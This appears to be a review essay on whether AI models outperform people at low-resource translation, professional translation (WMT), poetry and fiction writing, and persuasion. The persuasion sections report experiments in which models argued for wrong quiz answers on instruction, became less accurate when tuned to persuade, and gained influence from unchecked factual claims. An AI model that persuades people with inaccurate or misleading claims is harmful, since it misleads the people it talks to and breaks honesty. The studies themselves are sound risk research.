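Olympiad problems fit on a page or two, while the benchmark *Machine Translation from One Book* (MTOB) uses a whole grammar book for Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the model gets the book, a word list and 375 sentences with English translations, and then has to translate new sentences between Kalamang and English, in both directions.

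The human baseline is one person who learned Kalamang from the same materials. A model that beat this learner could still be worse than up to 95% of the people who might have tried, by the formula used earlier for the contract lawyers. The learner was also a beginner, so beating them wouldn't show that the model knew Kalamang well.

Which part of the book a model uses also matters. The book contains example sentences, such as "bal se sorat koraru" ("The dog has bitten the fish"), and explanations of the grammar, such as how the ending *-at* marks the fish as the object. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) prompted models with only the examples or only the rest of the book, and found that the explanations helped little. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) started from this result and ran similar tests on Kanuri, a language spoken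 around Lake Chad.

A model that translates Kalamang well may therefore have learned from the examples rather than from the grammar lessons. This may no longer be true of the best models, since Opus 4.8 can work out rules from a handful of sentences and explain them well enough to satisfy an olympiad jury. The translations are also hard to score. In the Kanuri study, native speakers disagreed about which translation of an English sentence was the most natural, so a model can lose marks for a translation that some of them prefer.

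## Do models translate and write better than professionals?

The human baseline for Kalamang was a single beginner. For widely spoken languages, testers can hire professionals, as the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) does for its annual contest. The organisers send the same texts to translation agencies and dozens of AI systems, then ask people who know both languages to judge the results. In 2025, the judges rated the best system's translation above the agency's in nine of 15 language pairs. In blind comparisons of stories and poems, the results have varied depending on who the readers were.

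### The 2018 claim of human parity

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018) claimed that Microsoft's system translated news as well as professionals did, and much better than non-professionals recruited online. Bilingual crowd workers scored English translations of Chinese texts from WMT's 2017 contest, one sentence at a time. The paper claimed parity because the system's scores weren't significantly different from the professionals'. Under this definition, a weak test makes parity easier to reach, because any difference is harder to detect with fewer sentences or less careful judges.

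Two groups re-examined the claim in the same year, Läubli and colleagues in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* and Toral and colleagues in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity in Neural Machine Translation*. Toral and colleagues had professional translators and non-experts judge the translations. The professionals agreed with one another more than the non-experts did and distinguished the human translations from the machine's more clearly.

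Läubli and colleagues found that professional translators preferred human translations more strongly when judging whole articles than when judging single sentences. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) gives an example from the translator Daniel Hahn that helps explain why. The French line "T'es fatigué, toi?" means "Are you tired?" In the book Hahn was translating, the characters had spoken more formally until then, so the familiar "toi" marks a change in their relationship. A judge who saw only that line would find nothing wrong with "Are you tired?"

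Toral and colleagues also noticed that half of the Chinese test sentences were translations of English news stories. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and to keep traces of the original language, which makes it easier to translate back. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) confirmed that professionals can tell human from machine translation when the evaluation is done properly. It evaluated entries from WMT's 2020 contest using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which professional translators mark every error they find. With the usual weights, a passage with $M$ major and $m$ minor errors gets a penalty of about $5M + m$. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) lists the average penalties.

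| 2020 contest | Human translations | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English→German | 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 | 2.02 |
| Chinese→English | 3.43 and 3.62 | 5.03 |

For Chinese, the best system made the equivalent of one major error per passage. The judges in the WMT contest, who included crowd workers, had ranked the same translations quite differently. So professionals still had a clear lead in 2020, but it could fail to show up in a contest with the wrong judges.

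### Human translations at WMT since 2022

That lead has since shrunk or disappeared in many languages. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed the WMT contests in which annotators had marked errors under MQM. A human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. The 2024 human translations ranked second for Japanese→Chinese, eighth for English→Spanish, and sixth and ninth for English→German, which had two.

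*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger and harder contest. The organisers used only texts originally written in the source language, and for news, speech and social media they chose texts that a program predicted would be difficult. For most language pairs, annotators marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. The two pairs with negative scores used MQM penalties, so scores closer to zero are better.

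| 2025 contest | Human translation | Best system | Place of the human translation | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English→Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 | 0.69 |
| English→Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 | 0.53 |
| English→Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 | 0.28 |
| English→Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Japanese→Chinese | −3.5 | −4.4 | 1 | – |
| English→Korean | −1.9 | −2.5 | 1–3 | – |
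| English→Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 2 | 0.17 |
| English→Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2–3 | 0.85 |
| Czech→Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 4–6 | 0.35 |
| English→Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 5–8 | 0.64 |
| English→Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3–4 | one annotator |
| English→Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 6 | 0.57 |
| English→Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 | 0.23 |
| Czech→German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 9–12 | one annotator |
| English→Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 | 0.36 |

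A range of places means that the human translation was not significantly different statistically from the translations ranked near it. Agreement is the correlation between annotators' scores on passages they all judged.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in 12 of the 15 pairs. The human translation ranked first alone in five pairs and tied for first in Korean. The 2025 results don't support, as a general rule, Kim and colleagues' conclusion from the 2024 results that the human translation is no longer the best available. For Japanese→Chinese, the human translation rose from second place in 2024 to first in 2025, though on different texts.

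Some of the machine wins mean little. In Maasai, a language of Kenya, the human translation scored less than 10 points out of 100, and Gemini beat it by 0.2 points with a translation that the judges considered almost useless. Other wins are more convincing. At least eight systems beat the human translation into Russian, and the best was 13 points ahead.

### How good were the human translations?

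WMT gets its human translations from professional agencies, and different sponsors pay for different languages. Kocmi and colleagues warn that these translations may contain errors and may not be checked as carefully as a sworn translation or a published novel would be. The contest therefore compares systems with an agency's ordinary work, not with the best translators of a language or with the same agency's work on a job where mistakes would have serious consequences.

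A weak human translation may partly explain the Russian result. Two AI judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, scored 13 of the human translations, and the Russian one had the lowest average. But the Icelandic one had the second lowest, and people ranked it first by ten points, so the AI scores are only weak evidence that the Russian translation was poor.

Kim and colleagues found at least one marked error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated passages, depending on the contest. These percentages depend heavily on how strict the annotators were and how long the passages were. The 2022 English→Chinese translation came first despite having errors in 86% of its passages, while the 2023 Chinese→English translation came twelfth out of 16 with errors in 87%.

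The judging was uneven too. One annotator judged all the English→Czech translations, and one annotator, possibly the same person, judged all the Czech→German ones, so two of the machines' nine wins may each partly reflect one person's taste. English→Chinese had 39 annotators, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.23.

One of the WMT researchers, who had experience in human translation, rechecked 40 of the English→Serbian documents. The original annotators had overlooked words that don't exist in Serbian and had marked correct passages as errors. In the second evaluation, Gemini was still clearly better than the human translation. But the human translation was about level with the second- and third-place systems, whereas the official ranking had put it sixth.

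Automatic scores are not a reliable way to settle these doubts. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on them in every language pair but one, possibly because its developers had used similar scores to train it. But people gave its Egyptian Arabic translations 3.2 points out of 100. Many systems had written standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, a mistake that automatic scores tend not to reflect.

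Scores that measure closeness to a human translation can also mislead when that translation is wrong. Kim and colleagues replaced names in correct translations, for instance changing a painting by Vicente Siso into one by Pablo Picasso, and then scored the same machine translation against the correct and false versions. Of the five scoring programs that use a human translation, the two most reliable still gave a higher score against the false version in 23% and 27% of cases. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper from the AI company Cohere, calls a popular test set from 2024 mostly "solved". That judgement is about automatic scores on fairly easy texts and doesn't establish that the best systems outperform professionals.

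*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) supports the findings of the 2025 contest. It gave qualified annotators more time, and they found systems more accurate than the human translation. The systems' ranking changed with the evaluation method, so the paper does not name an overall winner.

WMT also changed the translations it compares systems with. According to WMT (2026), the reference translations for that year's contest are machine translations that people corrected, or that a program selected and checked. An automatic judge described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gave the corrected translations an average rank of 1.3, and translations that people had written from scratch an average rank of 13.3. The corrected translations may really be better, because each is a draft that someone has revised. Or the judge, itself a language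 model, may rank translations higher when they follow the structure of the original closely, as machine output usually does. The paper leaves the question to human judges. If they agree with the program, systems will need to be compared with translators who start from machine output, because beating translators who work alone won't show that a system does as well without a translator as with one.

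The best system of 2025 made fewer or less serious errors than a professional agency did on everyday texts in about half of the languages tested. But nobody has shown, for any language pair, that a system translates better than every professional.

### Poems and stories

A story has no source text to check it against, so researchers mostly ask readers which of two texts they prefer, or how much they like each one, without saying who wrote them.

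Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, had ChatGPT-3.5 write poems in the style of ten famous poets. They showed 1,634 people a mixture of these and the poets' own poems. Readers correctly identified the author as human or machine 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the machine's poems higher than the poets' on qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

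ChatGPT-3.5 was already an old model by then, and few people would call it a better poet than Emily Dickinson. Porter and Machery attribute the result to most of their readers' inexperience with poetry. Readers found the machine's poems easier to understand, and took the difficulty of the human poets' work as a sign that a machine had written it. The experiment is therefore rather poor evidence about who writes better poems, though it is good evidence about what people with little experience of poetry enjoy at first reading.

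For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) commissioned writers with an MFA, the American graduate degree in creative writing, to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the same task. Twenty-eight readers with MFA training and a group of college-educated general readers then compared the excerpts in pairs, without knowing who had written which.

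When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human writers, while the general readers didn't share that preference. The researchers then gave a model extra training, called fine-tuning, on each author's books. After that, both groups preferred the model's excerpts, the general readers by a wider margin. AI-writing detectors flagged 97% of the models' earlier excerpts but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models.

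This is strong evidence that a model can beat trained writers at a short imitation. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the result held even with the readers who had been hardest to please. However, the MFA-trained writers were imitating someone else rather than submitting their own best work, and imitation suits a model trained on everything that person had published. The study also didn't compare the models with the award-winning authors themselves, so a fine-tuned model that imitates a Nobel laureate better than an MFA graduate does could still write much worse than the laureate.

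### Inventing words

Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025) tried to measure creativity with language more directly in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*. They gave a test to 24 students and 24 language models. In eight tasks, the participants had to come up with new words and unusual phrases of up to five words. Answers included "adogable" (for a word to do with dogs) and "fur missiles" (for small angry dogs).

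A program called OCSAI, which uses GPT-4, scored the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.52 and the students averaged 0.48, a statistically significant difference. The models scored higher on six of the eight tasks and about the same on a seventh. The students scored slightly higher on the eighth, which asked for harsher, equivalent and milder ways of saying something, such as "muddy tongue" for a gossip.

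The students were volunteers aged 19 to 25 who were studying English, and none was a native speaker, so beating them wouldn't make a model superhuman even if the scores were perfect. Four of the 24 model entries were repeat runs of models already in the test, with settings that make their output more random.

The scores measure less than their names suggest. "Elaboration" depends on the number of words in the answer. "Flexibility" comes from GPT-4-based scores for pairs of answers by the same person or model. Nobody measured whether an invented word made anyone laugh or whether another speaker could understand it without an explanation.

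Dinu and colleagues point out that OCSAI's scores correlate highly with people's ratings. But a program can rank the answers within each group correctly and still score one group too high. If OCSAI gave every model-written answer 0.04 more than people would, perhaps because it is a model too, its correlation with people's ratings within each group would be the same, but the whole gap between 0.52 and 0.48 would be an error. People could have checked for this by scoring even a few hundred of the 2,304 answers.

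Dinu and colleagues also read some of the answers themselves. They found that the models tended to make new combinations by following existing rules, while the students were more likely to break or extend the rules. The overall score doesn't distinguish between the two. If creativity with language means changing what other people can say, breaking or extending the rules is arguably more important.

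### Variety and length

A model can win most single comparisons and still produce a duller body of work than people do. If a model always writes the same story, and that story is better than 60% of the stories people submit to a magazine, the model will win 60% of blind comparisons with a random submission. But an editor who has room for ten stories, and receives 100 from people and 100 copies of the model's, will print only human stories, because about 40 of them are better than the model's.

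Real models vary their output far more than this, but the same reasoning applies to a smaller degree. A preference test scores texts one pair at a time, with each pair containing one text by a model. Variety is a property of the whole collection. If $d(x_i, x_j)$ is how different two texts are, the average difference among $n$ texts is

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i,x_j)$$

For the model with only one story, $D$ is zero, however good the story is.

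In a 2024 experiment, Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories and let some of them request ideas from GPT-4. Readers considered the stories with AI ideas better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative, but these stories were also more similar to one another. Because people wrote the stories, the experiment doesn't show how much variety a model has when it writes alone.

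A study in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* of the European Association for Machine Translation found a rich vocabulary and varied grammar in models' literary prose, but not in their news or poetry. Even so, the models' output was more homogeneous overall than human writing and clearly distinguishable from it, so texts with rich vocabularies can apparently still resemble one another.

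Fine-tuning on particular authors may make models' writing more varied. Fifty models, each trained on a different author, should produce texts that differ more than fifty texts from a single model. But that variety would come from the fifty authors, and the approach offers no obvious way to produce styles beyond theirs.

The comparisons described here also used texts much shorter than a book. The excerpts in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues were at most 450 words long. WMT's English fiction consisted of the first two chapters of an amateur story, about 10,000 words, and the annotators scored it in passages averaging 117 words. Systems got their best scores on fiction, but Kocmi and colleagues point out that the organisers hadn't selected the stories for difficulty, as they had the news and social media posts. They add that scoring a translation by marking its errors can give full points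 to one that loses the author's voice.

Testing whole books would be slow. At 250 words a minute, an 80,000-word novel takes more than five hours to read. Having 28 expert readers each compare the same two novels would take about 300 hours of reading in total, and a fair test would need many novels. Short excerpts can't replace whole books, because a reader can't tell from 450 words whether a plot holds together or whether a change from formal to familiar French has any effect. Success with excerpts is therefore weak evidence for or against success with novels.

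### Who decides what is better?

WMT defines a better translation as one with fewer and less serious errors, and has people who know both languages find them. This standard is reasonable for a news story or a contract, but it gives no credit for especially good translation. The researcher who rechecked the Serbian documents also marked passages that departed from the English wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. GemTrans, a middle-ranked system, had the most, with 5.7% of its words in such passages. The human translation was second with about 4.2%, and Gemini had around 3.5%. GemTrans also made many grammatical errors, so whether it was better than its official rank depends on how much weight good phrasing is given relative to errors.

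Creative writing has no agreed list of errors, so the results of a comparison depend mostly on who judges it. General readers are the right judges of whether people will buy or enjoy machine-written stories, and by that standard models are doing well. Literary merit should be judged by people who have read enough to recognise a cliché, but these readers have their own biases. The expert readers and expert writers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues had the same kind of training, and some of the early preference for the human excerpts may have been a preference for the style that writing programmes teach. A stronger test would include critics, editors and novelists without an MFA, who might have chosen differently.

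Translated fiction needs judges who can assess the English and judges who can compare it with the original. languagehat quotes a report that a British company, GlobeScribe.ai, offers to translate a work of fiction with AI for $100. Buyers can tell whether the English is pleasant to read, but most can't read the original, so they can't tell what the translation has lost. Their satisfaction is therefore not evidence that the AI preserved as much of the original as a professional would have.

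## Can models out-persuade expert people?

Persuasion is easier to score than translation or poetry. Researchers can ask people whether their opinions have changed, whereas judging a translation or a poem takes taste and expertise. They have tested models this way against some of the best persuaders they could hire, including world champion debaters. The models won, apparently because they write much more in the same time.

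### Consultants, quiz partners and campaign advertisements

An early comparison with professionals dates from late 2023. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), eight American political consultants wrote short messages for and against three positions, such as the claim that US elections are rigged. The researchers asked GPT-4 to match the consultants' average length of 187 words. When 4,955 Americans read the messages, GPT-4's moved them 2 to 3 points further on a 100-point scale than the consultants' did. But GPT-4 led only on right-leaning messages, and the two did about equally well on left-leaning ones. All the consultants were Democrats, who may have been bad at arguing for things they oppose.

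Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) then tested persuasion in conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, they had 900 people debate either another participant or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents also received personal details about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. Participants' odds of coming to agree more with their opponent were 1.81 times as high against GPT-4 with these details as against a person without them. When one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81). Without the details, GPT-4 wasn't significantly more persuasive than people. The paper originally claimed that the details made GPT-4 more persuasive, but an *Author Correction* (2026) reported a miscalculation, and that difference was no longer statistically significant.

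The people in that experiment had no financial reason to argue well. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the human persuaders did. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions while chatting with a persuader, who had to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

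A quiz taker who ignored the persuader would have chosen the answer the persuader was pushing about half the time. Quiz takers chose that answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when the persuader was human. Claude's lead was larger when it was pushing a wrong answer (46% against 35%) than a right one (89% against 85%). DeepSeek v3, tested later, had no significant overall lead over the same human persuaders.

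Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about a point per question, mostly because quiz takers followed Claude's wrong answers less often. After a quiz taker had once been confident that Claude was arguing for a wrong answer, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time rather than 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

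Political campaigns mostly use advertisements, so a chatbot could be useful to them without being more persuasive than a person in conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no consistent evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more persuasive than a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. Newer models did better in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), where conversations with four chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for the advertisement. The researchers based that estimate on an adjusted figure from an earlier experiment, because a technical fault had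 replaced the video with a blank page.

The chatbots typically wrote about 600 words and replied to what each participant said, while the video did neither. The comparison therefore tells us about two ways a campaign could spend its money, but it can't show that a chatbot argues better than a person who can also talk with the voter.

### Debaters and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test so far. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations, and registered their plans before collecting the data. They published the paper in June 2026, then later revised it and added a follow-up survey.

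In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal, such as raising the state pension age, from 0 to 100. The participant then chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI arguing for the proposal, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. The AI persuaders were general-purpose models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade mainly by giving information.

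The researchers estimated the persuasive effect with a statistical model of this form:

$$y_{\text{after}} = \beta\,y_{\text{before}} + \text{issue} + \text{group} + \gamma k + u + v + \text{error}$$

The two $y$ terms are the participant's ratings, and $k$ is the number of these conversations the participant had already had. $u$ accounts for differences in skill between persuaders in the same group, and $v$ accounts for differences in how easily participants are persuaded. The group term is the persuasive effect, in points on the 100-point scale.

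| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | About 13 conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues known 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

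The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 crowd workers, who had competed over four rounds and 9,475 conversations. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters also chose the ten proposals, picking those they expected to argue most persuasively.

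The persuaders also had strong financial incentives. In every group except the random laypeople, the four best persuaders won between £250 and £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus per conversation of £15 multiplied by how persuasive they were relative to AI, so somebody half as persuasive earned £7.50. In earlier experiments, people might have lost because they weren't trying, but these payments make that explanation hard to believe here.

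AI led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among participants who had disagreed with the proposal beforehand, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to increase their agreement. In two of the experiments, slightly more participants dropped out when talking to a person, but AI stayed ahead even after the researchers allowed for the explanation least favourable to it.

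It is less clear that the experts were skilled at this particular task. The canvassers were paid £140 an hour and did about as well as the tournament winners, who were talented amateurs. Experience talking to people on doorsteps may not prepare someone to type arguments about a subject like the Parthenon Marbles. The tournament winners, however, had already won at this same task, and AI beat them by 5.6 points.

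### Coaching, and the best individuals

Go and chess players have improved by studying programs that beat them, so Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a chance to do the same. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI and read its instructions. They could also review their own old conversations, see how far each had moved the participant, and check what the AI would have written in their place at any point. The sessions gave them their first feedback on how persuasive they had been.

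After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but they were only about 1 point more persuasive, which is within the margin of error. AI still led by 4.1 points in an analysis that compares debaters only with the AI conversations in their own experiment. In the same analysis, AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 in the table. A longer course might help more, but most people who argue for a living will never get even eight hours of this coaching.

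An average can hide a few exceptional people, so the researchers also estimated the persuasive effect of each individual in the first two experiments. They had 318 estimates for 275 people, because each coached debater had one from before coaching and one from after. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, while AI's effect in the same analysis was 13.9 points.

Debaters averaged fewer than 20 conversations each in the first experiment, too few to measure one person precisely, so the method pulls each person's estimate towards the average of their group. This makes the estimates more accurate overall, but it also makes an exceptional persuader look more ordinary. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were above AI's by a margin that would count as significant in a single test. Luck alone would have produced about 16 such results if every one of these people had been exactly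 as good as AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues also calculate that a new persuader drawn from any of the groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of being more persuasive than AI. This assumes that persuasive ability follows a bell curve, and 56 debaters are too few to show whether that holds for the most persuasive people. Without that assumption, the formula used earlier for contract lawyers applies, and up to 5.2% of such debaters could still be better than AI even if AI truly beat all 56.

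There is therefore a good case that AI is superhuman at persuasion in the strict sense, as long as we specify the people it is compared with and the conditions. No person tested was reliably better than AI at changing a stranger's opinion in a short typed chat. Few claims of superhuman reading, translation or writing are as well supported.

### Asking for money

The fourth experiment used money because participants give nothing up when they move a slider, and some may have moved it to be polite. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a canvassing firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed the model to explain what a donation would achieve in practice.

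In the revised paper, participants gave 14.7 pence more on average after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser. The June version reported a difference of 10.8 pence, with the AI raising donations by 17.2 pence over the control group and the canvassers by 6.4. In that version, the share of participants who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave also gave more. Participants rated the AI higher on all 14 questions about the conversation, including some about tactics its instructions hadn't mentioned, such as getting people to plan how they would donate.

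This result is the best evidence against the idea that AI changes only what people say. The cause was also one the professionals knew well. But participants were giving away a bonus they had just received, and only £1 was at stake. Canvassers normally have to persuade strangers to give their own money, often every month, and that remains untested.

### Why the AI was more persuasive

In the first experiment, debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second. To test whether these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to wait about as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length.

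Getting models to write to length was surprisingly awkward, since some kept overshooting and others undershooting. The researchers corrected for this by changing the requested length every day. If $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average length, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far, and $p_t$ is the share of the conversations already collected, the new request was

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1-p_t}$$

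Suppose the target average is 51 words, and a model has averaged 60 halfway through. The model is then asked for 42 words, which would bring the final average to 51 if it kept to that length for the second half.

With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 points.

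Participants' ratings suggest that the long messages had made the AI's arguments seem stronger and more informative. Under the limits, ratings for the strength of the AI's arguments and for how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by about half as much, and participants found the restricted AI more human.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of checkable factual claims is crucial to persuasion. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the restricted one made 12. Across the groups of people and models, differences in this number accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Once the researchers took the number of claims into account, AI and people no longer clearly differed in persuasiveness.

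In the revised paper, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants have little chance to check claims during a 14-minute chat, so a persuader may lose nothing by making them up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

Earlier experiments had suggested the same thing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or giving it personal details about the participant had less effect. The methods that increased persuasion did so by getting models to use more information, and they also made the models less accurate.

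The number of claims may not be the whole explanation. Persuaders who make more claims usually also write more, and nobody has varied the number of claims while keeping message length fixed. The 89% also comes from a correlation among a small number of group averages, which tend to correlate more strongly than individual conversations do.

The debaters' figures are also a problem for the theory. Coaching increased their claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies that they made roughly 3 before coaching and 4.5 after it. The restricted AI made 12. The researchers' analysis treats equal proportional increases in claims as having equal effects, so if tripling the AI's claims from 12 to 37 added 4.2 points, the restricted AI should have beaten the coached debaters by between 3 and 4 points. Instead they tied, so the debaters must have done something else well, or the AI something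 badly, that a count of claims doesn't capture.

Telling a model to give more information doesn't always make it more persuasive. When Chen and colleagues reused the instructions that had worked best in the *Levers* study, three models became slightly more persuasive, but GPT-4.1's effect dropped from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. In the quiz experiment, DeepSeek v3 wrote more than three times as many words as people did but had no significant overall lead over them.

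Liu and colleagues suggest that confidence may matter. Of the several message features they analysed together, including length, only the use of words such as "completely" and "totally" helped to explain Claude's lead. But DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude and was less persuasive, so confident wording can't be the whole explanation either. A two-option quiz question leaves less room for evidence than an argument about immigration, so different things may well persuade people in each setting.

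The choice of model also matters, although studies disagree about how much. Claude models were the most persuasive in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, and Grok was the least. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (2025) found no significant difference between model families, but it had only three to five results per family, from older models.

### Is speed a language skill?

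One could argue that the AI won only because it writes faster, and that it is no more skilled than a good debater. At the debaters' pace of 54 words in 95 seconds, one AI message of 294 words would take more than eight minutes to write, and six would take most of an hour, which is longer than any participant would wait.

This has some merit, but typing fast only helps someone who has something to say. Even with unlimited typing speed, a debater would still need to think of 37 relevant claims during the conversation and fit them to what the other person had just said. The debaters had each done about eight hours of research and made about three such claims. Much of the AI's advantage probably comes from memory, as Oh and Linzen argue for text prediction. We accept that a chess program plays better than its opponent even if it also calculates faster, and we normally consider people better at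 arguing if they know a great deal and can recall it instantly.

Whether the advantage counts as superhuman therefore depends on the test. AI beat the experts on the unrestricted test, which matters more for judging danger, but only tied with them on the restricted one, which isolates the AI's choice of words and arguments.

Matching coached elite debaters still takes a high level of skill. Older models showed similar results. GPT-4 matched political consultants at a length of 187 words. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, it was told to write only one or two sentences at a time, yet it was no less persuasive than people who wrote more. For the same number of words, models seem about as persuasive as good human persuaders, and there is no clear evidence yet that they are better.

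The restricted test may have underestimated the AI. Researchers instructed it to persuade with information, a strategy they had picked because it worked when messages could be long. A model trained to persuade in 50 words might use a different strategy, such as asking a question or telling a story. The test also limited speed and length at the same time, so it can't show which limit mattered more.

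The unrestricted test may have underestimated people for a different reason. To keep AI-written text out of the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, and people couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. A campaign office would have polished paragraphs ready to paste and several people working on each answer. If ten debaters with such paragraphs could match the AI, its advantage would mainly be lower cost. Nobody has run this experiment, and it would be more useful than another one with lone debaters.

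### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants to answer the same questions again, five to ten months after most of them had first done so. AI had initially moved opinions by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 points (about 15%) remained. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and their earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

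Two measurements can't show how the effect faded. If it shrank at a steady rate, it halved every two to four months, but it could equally have lost most of its strength in the first week and then stayed at about 2 points. The difference matters to anyone trying to influence a vote, because the effect of a conversation the day before an election has to last only a day. The researchers hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, and people who answer a survey ten months later may differ from those who ignore it.

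Nearly all of these effects come from a single conversation on each issue, but many people now talk to a chatbot every day. Repeated conversations might keep opinions from drifting back, or change them further each time. They could also make people harder to persuade, as happened with the quiz takers once they had noticed Claude arguing for wrong answers. A chatbot that makes 37 claims per conversation gives people many chances to notice a false one. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, so people don't seem to discount a message merely because it comes from an AI. An experiment with weekly conversations over several months could show which effect of repetition is stronger.

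### Typed chats with strangers

Every conversation in these experiments was typed. Speech would remove much of the AI's advantage in speed, because a listener can't take in 294 words any faster from a machine than from a person. Meeting face to face would also let a canvasser use eye contact and a friendly manner, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite research suggesting that this might help less than one would expect. Political videos are only slightly more persuasive than the same message in writing, and in another experiment skilled, non-judgmental listening over video didn't make people more persuasive.

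The persuaders and participants were also strangers, whereas much persuasion happens between people who know each other. An AI's 37 facts about vaccines may persuade someone less than a few words from their family doctor. People might come to trust a chatbot in a similar way after using it for years, but a 14-minute experiment can't measure that effect.

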